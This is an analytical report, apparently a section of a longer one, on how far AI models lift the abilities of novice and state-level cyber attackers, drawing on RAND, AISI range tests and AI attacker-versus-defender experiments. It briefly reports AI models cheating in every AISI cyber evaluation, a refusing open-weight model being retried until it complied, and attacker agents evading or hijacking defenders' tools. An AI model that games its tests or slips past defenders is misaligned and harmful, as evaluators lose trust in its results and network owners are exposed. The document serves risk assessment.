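Onboarding uplift matters for low-skill attackers because it increases the number of people who can begin. It doesn't help an APT, whose operators learned the basics long ago. An APT would gain from execution uplift at its bottlenecks, but the trial could hardly have detected such uplift because nearly everyone failed the harder chains.

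Some of the onboarding effect might not carry over to crime. A volunteer who gets stuck has little reason to continue, and a chatbot that offers encouragement and a next step may keep them going. An attacker who expects to make money already has a reason to continue, and has more than eight hours.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes a similar effect in much more detail, but for only one person. An undergraduate with about six years of experience in running computer systems, but none in hacking, worked with an AI agent framework for almost a year. Her results on five challenges from an Austrian competition were compared with those of 29 people who had tried the same challenges. The AI mainly gave her an overview of the field, a structure to follow and guidance, which made the early stages less demanding. The student also co-wrote the paper,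 which rightly reports no significance tests on a single case. The study makes the onboarding idea more plausible but does not show how common or large the effect is.

### The same challenges, with agents

The models in the trial were out of date by the time RAND published it. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Unlike a chatbot that gives advice, an agent runs commands itself and uses the output to choose what to try next. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

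The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. They supervised the agents lightly, stepping in when processes stopped responding. Challenges that nearly all the trial's participants had failed therefore required little from the operator beyond starting the agents and keeping them running.

In one case, a model found that a different model had already made progress on the target, and used that progress to save time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. Because this model started with an advantage that the trial's participants did not have, its time and cost are probably too low, though this hardly explains such a large difference between the two studies.

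RAND changed three things between the trial and the retest, so their results do not contradict each other. It replaced models from 2025 with models from 2026, chatbots with agents, and inexperienced users with researchers who mostly let the agent work. Because all three changed together, the retest cannot show how much each contributed to the difference in results.

Other work suggests that the switch to agents mattered a lot. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Wiz Research and Irregular, evaluated agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last two of which were also in RAND's trial. The agents were generally very good at directed tasks in ten lab challenges modelled on serious real-world vulnerabilities. The comparison is loose because RAND used different challenges, but it suggests that the trial's participants got much less out of some models than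 those models could have achieved by running commands themselves.

A study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, gives a rough idea of how much the newer models alone might explain. It estimated how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, this task length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. RAND dates the trial's models to August 2025 and the retest's capabilities to April 2026. The trend implies that task length multiplied by about 2.6 over those eight months (2^(8/5.7)). Giving one model, GPT-5.3 Codex, five times as much text to work with raised its task length from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, or about 3.4 times. An agent can use that much text without anyone's help, but a chatbot has to wait for the person's next message,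 and a discouraged novice may stop replying.

Forescout, a security company, also moved from chat prompts to agents when it repeated an earlier test of whether AI could help someone with limited experience find and exploit vulnerabilities. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* reports that some public models could now do this without elaborate prompting. But results varied widely between models, and the models still often reported flaws that didn't exist, which is a bigger problem for novices than for experts.

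### What the retest leaves open

No novices took part in RAND's second study, although its title refers to them. The researchers inferred that novices could do the same because the prompts required no expertise. That inference is reasonable for a prepared challenge because the agent did nearly all the work. But the researchers knew that each target was vulnerable and what a successful attack would look like, and they could recognise a stalled process. RAND notes that some people without a technical background may find installing and running Claude Code daunting, although chatbots can help with that.

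A criminal also has to choose a target for the agent. Wiz Research and Irregular found that agents did worse when testers gave them a broader, more realistic task instead of a specific target. A novice who doesn't know which of a company's systems is weak has to give the agent this broader kind of task. Low prices partly make up for this, because if a full set of attacks costs less than $20, a criminal can afford many failures and move on to other weak targets.

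The trial also had no defenders. The vulnerable target systems did not respond to attacks, so the agents lost nothing by acting in ways a defender would notice. Sperisen and colleagues therefore recommend tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They also suggest that CTFs may be close to saturation, and point out that AI may be helping defenders, which a test of attack alone does not measure.

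This limit matters less for low-skill attackers, because nobody is monitoring many of their targets. RAND considers it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they cannot already. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an attacker who breached 14 companies in this way. The retest provides very little evidence about APTs, because breaking into a passive system is not what limits state operators, and neither stealth nor persistence affected whether an agent succeeded.

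### Helping a user and replacing one

A chatbot's own test score can be much higher than what a novice achieves with its advice, because the novice misunderstands the advice or gives up. An agent carries out the attack itself, and the novice only has to start it and leave it alone, so the agent's score is a fair estimate of what the novice can do to a similar target.

The RAND trial bears on Irregular's method of estimating uplift, which assumes that users can get from a model everything it can do alone. If the trial's models could have solved the harder chains as agents, then RAND's participants got far less from them than the method assumes. RAND did not test those models as agents, so it is uncertain whether they could have. The assumption seems much more likely to hold for agents and prepared targets.

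A test of the model alone can underestimate what an expert could do with it, because the two together may succeed where each would fail alone. The expert can choose a promising part of a program for the model to search, notice that a failed exploit nearly worked, and stop the model before it sets off an alarm.

Anthropic entered Claude in competitions in 2025. In one between teams from large technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. A good security researcher working with Claude could have used its early solutions and spent the two days on the remaining challenges.

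### NeuroGrid: a larger comparison without random assignment

Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers far more people than RAND's trial. The company, which sells cybersecurity training, ran a three-day competition called NeuroGrid in November 2025, with 36 challenges in nine areas. Of the 1,078 teams that attempted at least one challenge, 958 had only human members and 120 used AI agents under human supervision.

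The table compares the AI-assisted teams with the human-only teams. A speed of 2 means the AI-assisted teams took half as long.

| Teams compared | Solve rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

Among the best teams, the AI-assisted teams' advantage in solving challenges was at its smallest and their advantage in speed was at its largest. Hack The Box's press release misleadingly presented the last speed figure as "up to 4.1x more output for elite teams". The figure compares median times among teams that solved a challenge, and the best AI-assisted teams did not solve four times as many challenges. The top human-only team solved all 36, while the top AI-assisted team solved 32, and three challenges went unsolved by every AI-assisted team.

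The competition also cannot show that AI caused the differences, because teams chose their own group. People who enter an AI agent in a hacking contest may be more skilled or more committed than the average entrant. More than half of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge solved none, compared with about a quarter of the AI-assisted teams, but some of those human-only teams probably looked at one challenge and left. The competition lacked the random assignment that makes RAND's trial informative despite its size, although Hack The Box calls the competition a "controlled comparison". The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that employers should train their staff to work with AI.

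The ratio is 1.7 rather than 3.2 among teams that solved at least one challenge. In that group, AI-assisted teams solved 27% of the challenges and human-only teams solved 16%. The averaging method may also have raised the 3.2 figure. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few human teams solved. For example, if the solve rates for AI-assisted and human-only teams were 50% and 40% on one challenge and 5% and 1% on another, the average ratio would be 3.1, although the AI-assisted teams solved only about a third more overall.

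The speed figures are also uncertain. If Hack The Box took the top 5% within each group, the 4.1 figure depends on six AI-assisted teams. Hack The Box reports that, among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI-assisted teams were 43% faster, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. The two accounts may use different averages. Hack The Box also says the weaker AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than their human-only counterparts, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

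That last finding, the most relevant to low-skill attackers, suggests that in late 2025 people still needed some skill to notice that an agent was getting nowhere. In RAND's retest a few months later, newer models needed only light supervision, so this problem may have shrunk, at least on challenges they can solve within an hour.

### Does AI level skill or reward it?

If AI helps novices more than experts, it narrows the gap between them, and the main danger is a larger number of capable criminals. If it helps experts more, the people who are already dangerous pull further ahead. The 18- and 5-point gains in RAND's trial favour the first possibility, and Aguirre and colleagues connect them to similar effects in other studies. Hack The Box's speed figures favour the second.

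Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Solve rate, unlike speed, is capped at 100%. A team that already solves 60% of the challenges cannot solve 3.2 times as many, so the advantage in solve rate has to shrink among good teams even if AI helps them a great deal. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on RAND's easiest chain.

The difficulty of the task probably matters more, because the same model can narrow the gap between novices and experts on easy tasks and widen it on hard ones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model can do a task alone 90% of the time. A novice who succeeds 5% of the time without it gains 85 percentage points, while an expert who already succeeds 80% of the time gains perhaps 15. On a task that neither the model nor the novice can do, the novice gains nothing, but an expert with the model might go from 10% to 30%.

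A saturated test will therefore always show levelling, because once an agent solves everything, all its users get the same perfect score and those who started lowest have gained the most. This effect would be real, but only for targets like those in the test. Low-skill attackers can choose such targets, whereas an APT's target may be far harder than anything in the test.

How people use AI in practice also gives some support to the idea that it helps skilled people more. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in a later Hack The Box competition, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents, but only 33 of the top 100 did. The agents' accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. Pogorelec and the company both accept that this does not show the agents put those teams at the top. Strong teams may have adopted agents first.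 The University of Edinburgh researchers likewise found that AI coding assistants mostly helped cybercriminals who were already skilled, because the tools still took considerable knowledge to use well.

People can also apply their skill to building the system around the model. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes competitors who were consistently the fastest because they ran several models at once. A small model quickly handled the easiest challenges, a slower one reasoned longest, and a coordinating model passed discoveries between them and restarted any that got stuck. Anthropic considers the system attackers build around a model a more lasting sign of a high-risk actor than the techniques they use. A well-funded state group can build such a system, while a novice has to wait until someone sells or publishes one. The group's advantage may then disappear quickly, as the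 step from chatbots to Claude Code suggests.

### The missing trial with experts

No published randomised trial appears to have measured how much current models help expert hackers or state operators. The technical participants in RAND's trial come closest, but they had only some experience in cybersecurity, which is far short of an APT's skill. NeuroGrid's best teams may have included experts, but they chose whether to use AI and worked on puzzles with no defenders.

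Developers do ask experts to test models. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation by Amazon's own security teams that was unusually relevant to APTs. The teams tried to get the model to help develop malware that security software would not detect, and to find serious flaws in versions of open-source programs released before those flaws were fixed. These tasks correspond to two of an APT's bottlenecks, stealth and the supply of zero-days.

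But Krishna and colleagues describe no comparison group without the model, so the evaluation cannot show how much the model helped the experts. Their main finding was that the model or its content filters blocked the more advanced requests. That is useful evidence about safeguards, but a state with its own model, or one that has found a way around the filters, would not face those safeguards, and the uplift to such an attacker would still be unknown.

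The Lyptus study also involved experts, ten of them, but its results show how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model can do, not how much faster an expert becomes with the model's help. Some experts might save nearly all of the three hours a task would take, while others might lose time checking work that they could have done properly themselves.

A proper trial would be difficult to run because few people have the necessary skills and their time is expensive. If 20 experts were split equally into a group with AI and a group without, and about half of them succeeded overall, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap in success rates were around 60 percentage points or more. Researchers could learn more from the same number of experts by having each one do some tasks with AI and others without, in random order, which would reduce the effect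 of differences in skill. They would also need tasks that experts often fail without AI, since easy tasks would leave no room for AI to improve the results.

Testing stealth and persistence would make the trial even harder. Participants would have to face defenders who respond, and an eight-hour session is too short to test persistence. RAND's trial took about four months to run and another four to publish, and the models it used were obsolete by then. The results of a longer trial might describe models that nobody uses any more.

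Governments employ people who could take part in such trials, and they have strong reasons to run them in secret and not to publish results showing exactly where AI helps an intelligence service. Outside government, most evidence about APTs will probably continue to come from tests of models working alone. Testers can make those tests harder by adding defences and larger networks, but the tests still won't measure what an expert adds.

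## The UK AI Security Institute: from graded tasks to a hardened network

AISI, which commissioned RAND's trial, has itself tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, and it has had to replace its tests several times because models became too capable for them. It began by questioning chatbots, moved on to CTFs, and then built cyber ranges. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network designed to resist attack. Each new test added something the previous one left out, so together they show fairly clearly which of an attacker's problems models can now solve. By the spring of 2026, models could supply most of what a low-skill attacker lacks. It is still unknown whether they can hide from people who are looking for them, because nobody was watching for intruders in AISI's ranges.

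### Four tiers of human skill

AISI's "narrow" tasks are CTFs that each test one kind of skill, such as cryptography, web exploitation, reverse engineering or vulnerability research. AISI sorts them into four tiers by the experience a person would typically need. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) gives the tiers for 70 of the suite's 96 tasks.

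| Tier | Experience a person typically needs | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little experience in security | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

AISI's example of a technical non-expert is a data analyst, so many low-skill attackers would fall below this scale. The boundaries are also rough. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had described apprentice-level tasks as needing less than a year of experience. Years of experience are a crude measure of a task's difficulty, since someone can work in security for a decade without writing an exploit.

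Models began to complete apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and expert-level ones in 2025. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. That figure is an average over five attempts per task, a stricter measure than the pass@30 that Anthropic used for Claude 4. But AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads or writes) for each attempt in the top two tiers, twenty times the limit for the lower two.

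The lower tiers no longer distinguished between the best models. According to The Decoder, every leading model had fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon after Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 scored 99% on the practitioner tier and 71.4% on the expert tier. Mythos Preview's expert score here was 68.6%, a little below the April figure, while GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. All four expert scores are consistent with 105 attempts, for example five at each of 21 tasks. If AISI used 105 attempts, GPT-5.5 had only three more successes than Mythos Preview, too few to rank the two models.

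AISI also tracks a cyber time horizon, which is the length of task, in human-expert time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. Lyptus Research used the same kind of measure with a 50% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated the doubling time at 4.7 months as of February 2026, down from 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI's task suite is now nearly too easy to measure such models, because it has only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt.

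Long tasks aren't necessarily difficult. GPT-5.5 also solved those six tasks every time once AISI lifted a tight limit on tokens, but it failed more than a quarter of its attempts in the expert tier. At least some of the expert tasks it failed were probably fairly short but required unusual knowledge.

By early 2026, the narrow suite had little left to measure for low-skill attackers, because models could already do the kinds of task those attackers need help with, at least when somebody had prepared the target. The expert tier is more relevant to APTs, and models still failed there often enough for the score to be informative. But AISI acknowledges that the tasks cover only some of the abilities a real attack requires, and the skills it lists do not include stealth or persistence.

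### What an expert-level score means for the user

The tier names describe the person who could solve a task unaided. That person has abilities the task does not test, so a model that solves expert tasks does not necessarily turn its user into an expert. Someone with ten years in security can also decide which of a company's systems is worth attacking, recognise that an approach is hopeless, and judge how likely an action is to be detected.

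Human skill is also more predictable than a model's. A person who can solve expert-level problems can almost certainly solve apprentice-level ones, so a colleague knows roughly what to trust them with. AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly but easily complete others that people find hard, so a user who knows that a model succeeds 73% of the time still can't tell which answers to trust.

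The score is still relevant to the danger from low-skill attackers, because RAND's retest suggests that they may be able to hand the whole job to a model. This is closer to hiring a specialist than to being trained, and the model may refuse the job or misinterpret it.

A model at this level gives an APT more speed and scale. It gives the group a new ability only if it can solve problems that the group's own staff cannot. The tier is defined by what experienced people can do, so even a perfect score would not show whether the model can solve such problems.

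### The Last Ones

AISI saw early on that capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) would not be enough. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that CTFs were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders do. AISI wanted ranges with realistic network layouts, several operating systems and defensive tools, but the layouts came well before the defensive tools.

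AISI's first well-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

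Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps. An attacker who needs the database gains little from reaching step 18, but a criminal might gain something, since an intruder halfway through a network can already steal or encrypt a good deal.

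Long chains of steps also make completion rates very sensitive to small changes in reliability. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a success rate of about 96.3% per step to finish 30% of attempts (0.3^(1/32)). Raising that rate to about 98.4% would double the completion rate to 60%. This is only an illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry some of them, but it helps explain why a model can go from never finishing a range to finishing it regularly without a large change in skill.

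Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to reliably distinguish 6 completions from 3. The same caution applies to GPT-5.5, which completed 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and 3 of 10 according to AISI's later account. Still, models are clearly improving on the range, since none had finished it before April 2026.

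For low-skill attackers, this result mattered more than the expert-tier score. In 2024 the NCSC had expected AI to give novices no uplift in moving through a network after getting in. Two years later a model could sometimes do all of it alone. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once somebody had gained access to them. Many criminals attack such networks, and familiar methods are often enough to get in.

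The same result is weak evidence of how a model would handle the problems an APT faces. AISI had built a route to the goal into the range, so the model did not need a zero-day or a new way through. The range had no defensive tools, nobody monitored it, and models faced no penalty for triggering alerts. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system. Twenty hours of work is also much shorter than an operation in which a group has to keep its access for months.

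AISI let each run use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at advertised prices. A petty criminal can afford that, so money does not separate the two kinds of attacker here. The models were still making progress when they reached the limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised the scores further. AISI found more generally that such limits affect how capable a model appears and how fast the whole field seems to be advancing.

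### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, which runs equipment such as a power station or a factory. Sabotage of these systems is mainly a concern with state-linked groups, because it gives criminals little they can sell. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete the range. AISI warned against treating this failure as evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the office-computing part and never reached the specialised equipment.

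The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. That removed one reason for thinking industrial targets were out of reach. But this network had no defenders either. The test also ends when the model reaches the equipment, whereas a state that wants to be able to cut off a country's electricity in a crisis usually has to get in long beforehand and wait.

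Both ranges were now much less useful for measuring the best models. AISI had predicted in April that environments without defences would soon no longer be difficult enough to tell the most capable models apart. It began building harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC.

Cheating also makes all these scores harder to interpret. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal through a fault in the test may lack the skill the testers wanted to measure. But looking for unintended faults is a large part of hacking, so a model that cheats is not necessarily weak.

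### Zero Energy

Zero Energy was AISI's hardest range when the institute published results in December 2026. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, a plausible target for state espionage. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes three separately administered Windows networks, for corporate work, management and research. Their protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on the machines. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

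Zero Energy was new mainly because AISI planted no route to the goal. Designers of an ordinary range build in a solution, so they know one exists, and a model that has seen many puzzles can guess what sort of weakness to expect. AISI did not know whether anyone could solve Zero Energy. It asked the models to recover a reusable credential for the research network's main administrator account and gave them no hints about how to do it.

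| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

OpenAI made all three models. It released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol is older. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that would be far above anything AISI had seen on its much easier ranges in April.

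Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI had kept raising its forecasts during the year, but progress still exceeded them.

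The models' methods are more relevant to APTs than their speed. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges. It is much closer to how a state's researchers study a difficult target than to solving a puzzle. The supply of skilled researchers is one limit on how many such targets even a well-funded group can study at once.

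### How much easier the test was than intended

AISI had meant the models to break into the range's outward-facing machines first, but a fault in the router let them reach protected internal services directly. They still had no login details. AISI described this starting point as "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker has already got past the outer defences.

Getting into a hardened network is one of an APT's bottlenecks, and because of the fault, Zero Energy now provides little evidence about whether a model can do it. It still provides evidence about what a model can do once inside. The fault presumably doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, if all three ran on the same version of the range. Real networks also have plenty of such faults, and a real intruder would have used one too.

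Two other technical choices may have helped the models. AISI turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for login secrets, because the set did not work well on simulated machines. The goal was to obtain a login secret, so that protection might have blocked some approaches. The systems also lacked security fixes released from September 2026 onwards, so a success against them does not by itself show that a model found a zero-day. Some of what the models did was new research, however.

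OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off during the tests. That is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, but an attacker with an ordinary account would use a version that refuses many such requests. The results may also understate the models' abilities, because the models had no internet access to look things up or download tools. According to Help Net Security, AISI thinks better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide could all improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so its tests do not fill the gap in the evidence on experts that remained after RAND's trial.

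### What Zero Energy left out

Some of the differences between Zero Energy and a real company network made the test easier, and others probably made it harder.

The most important omission from AISI's test was human defenders. Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system reviewed its alerts or responded to them. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted nearly two days, in which time a competent security team might have noticed the experiments and failed attempts, cut off the affected machines, and perhaps learned how the intruder worked. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as writing that the results are not evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team."

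The network also had no cloud identity service, an outside system that most large organisations now use to check who is logging in. AISI says that a network located entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today. The missing service could have made the network either easier or harder to attack, because a cloud service can detect suspicious logins that a local network would miss, but it also gives attackers another way in and the owner more settings to get wrong.

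The simulated network also had no users. A model therefore could not trick an employee into revealing a password, which is how many real attacks begin, and this makes the test harder than reality. The model also could not hide its activity among that of ordinary users. This would have made the test harder too if anyone had been monitoring the network, but nobody was.

The test did not measure persistence at all. A 42-hour run is long for an AI test and shows that a model can keep to a goal for that time, but not that it can keep its access to a network. Nobody changed the passwords, rebuilt a machine or removed the model's tools, so the models never had to regain access they had lost. An APT may have to do this repeatedly over many months.

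Real networks also contain old and forgotten systems, which Zero Energy did not. Haigh pointed out that the range may still be more secure than many working company networks. Given the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. But he warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

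These two judgements fit the two kinds of attacker quite well. A low-skill attacker can choose the badly run networks among that share, and the Zero Energy results suggest that weak internal security will not stop a model once it has access. An APT usually cannot choose its target this way. In the earlier invented example, a model that made entry certain would raise the state operator's chance of success to about 23%, but the 30% chance of staying unnoticed would then limit success more than all the other factors combined. Zero Energy did not measure the chance of staying unnoticed, and the router fault kept it from fully measuring entry.

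### A study with active defenders

AI systems can also act as defenders, which is cheaper than hiring a security team for every run. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 experiments in which AI attackers and AI defenders operated on the same network at the same time. Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes one of the two defending models and the agent software that both sides used. CYBER RANGES, which sells simulated networks for military and government training, provided the networks, and one of its staff is a co-author. The paper declares no competing interests.

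Claude Opus 4.6 was always the attacker, with instructions to imitate one of five known state-linked groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean). The defender was either Opus 4.6 or Alias Robotics' much smaller model, and it had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attack began. It could then read alerts, change passwords, block connections and isolate machines. The attacker had about five and a half hours.

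The attackers won all ten experiments on one network, which represented a technology company, and took over between 2 and 12 machines. The other network represented a healthcare provider and a government agency, and its parts were strictly separated. In all ten experiments on that network, the defenders held out or the result was a stalemate. Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout decided the outcome, whichever group the attacker imitated and whichever model defended.

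The split in results is less clear than it looks. In one experiment on the company network, the defender confined the attacker to two firewalls. The paper counts this as a win for the attacker, although its own rule required three machines or control of the whole domain. On the separated network, one attacker also took two machines, after the defender's session had ended, but the paper counts that as a successful defence.

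The defenders' contribution is also uncertain. In earlier work on the same two networks, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 4 hours to take over the company network and about 48 hours for the separated one. An attacker with five and a half hours would therefore probably have failed on the separated network even if it had been undefended. Balassone and colleagues reply, in effect, that longer sessions would have changed nothing, because the attackers had run out of ideas and were repeating themselves. The study used only two networks, which differed in leftover passwords as well as layout, so it cannot show that layout alone was decisive.

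The experiments are more informative about stealth. On the company network, the defender never noticed the attacker in three of the ten experiments. In the other seven, detection took between 8 minutes and about 2 hours, and the defender usually noticed because the attacker had scanned the network noisily or tried large numbers of passwords. None of the attackers encrypted or disguised their communications or removed their traces, even when they were imitating groups known for these precautions.

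In eight of the ten experiments on the company network, the attacker took over the defenders' own tool for managing machines. This hid its activity, apparently unintentionally, because its commands then looked like ordinary administration. The attacker could take over the tool because the login details supplied with it were still valid. When the defender had changed those details beforehand, it contained the attacker. Changing them in advance limited the damage more than anything the defenders did during an attack.

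The defender that noticed its attacker fastest, after 8 minutes, still lost 12 machines, the most in the study. An alert helps only if the defender responds well, and several defenders made mistakes such as locking themselves out. This could reassure a low-skill attacker, but an APT loses something by being noticed even when the defender responds badly, and the experiments did not measure that loss.

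Balassone and colleagues go further and argue that individuals can now operate like state-backed groups. Their evidence is that 55–80% of the methods the attackers used on the company network appear in public descriptions of the group they were imitating. But those descriptions include many methods that almost every intruder uses, and all five imitations began in the same way. The attackers also had no custom malware or protected communications and made no effort to conceal their traces, and these are much of what makes an APT difficult to deal with. The study better supports its more modest claim that AI could make it harder to work out who was behind an attack.

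The table compares the conditions in these tests.

| Condition | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | *Synthetic APTs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the goal | Planted | None planted | Some weaknesses left in place |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Meant to be outside, in effect inside | The outer zone |
| Automatic security software | No | Yes | Yes |
| Active defender | None | None | AI agent |
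| Duration | About 20 hours for a human expert | Median 15 or 43 hours | About 5.5 hours |

The last two columns leave a gap, because nobody has yet published a test in which a model of Astra's ability faced both strict separation and an active defender. On the separated network, Opus 4.6 failed mainly because it could not get from one part to another. The Astra models are much stronger, and Zero Energy also had separate parts, but the router fault weakened the kind of barrier that had stopped Opus 4.6. There is some reason to doubt that Astra would be much stealthier than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, since Astra scored 52% for evasion and Sol 51% in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

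AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to test two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. This would measure breaking in separately from moving around inside the network, which would give a better idea of which attackers a model helps. AISI has also said since April that it intends to use ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. These would be its first ranges to test stealth seriously.

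### When attackers get the models

Both kinds of attacker need to be able to use a model to benefit from it. Developers can monitor the use of a closed model, refuse requests and ban accounts. They lose most of that control over an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards and run it in private. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that AISI tested, refused a task, AISI tried again a few times until it complied.

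In its July comparison, AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as closed models released 4 months earlier. On the ranges, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly 7 months older. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

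The lag varies a lot between models and tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 5 months behind on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model 7 months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. A single headline figure might therefore overstate how much a model would help a low-skill attacker. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

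Open-weight models were also cheap to run. A full run on a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At DeepSeek's price, a criminal could try thousands of weak networks for a few thousand dollars and would need only a small share of the attempts to succeed.

Haigh, who cites a lag of 4 to 6 months, expects open-weight models with hacking abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027. AISI's wider range for the lag, counted from Astra's release, would put them between January and April of that year. Both estimates assume the lag stays the same. AISI cautions that its July results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In July, a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American closed models.

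The lag matters most to attackers who cannot build a better model or get hold of one. A low-skill attacker may first get such abilities without safeguards when a capable open-weight model is released, and may still need someone to package it in a form they can operate. A state can train or adapt its own models, assign skilled people to get around a developer's safeguards, or try to steal a closed model. It might still prefer an open-weight model for secret work, because no company could see what its operators were asking for. The owner of a poorly defended network can therefore expect a few months' warning before low-skill attackers have the capabilities AISI has tested, but a ministry targeted by an APT cannot count on any warning.

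## GPT-6 Astra: finding unknown flaws and staying unseen

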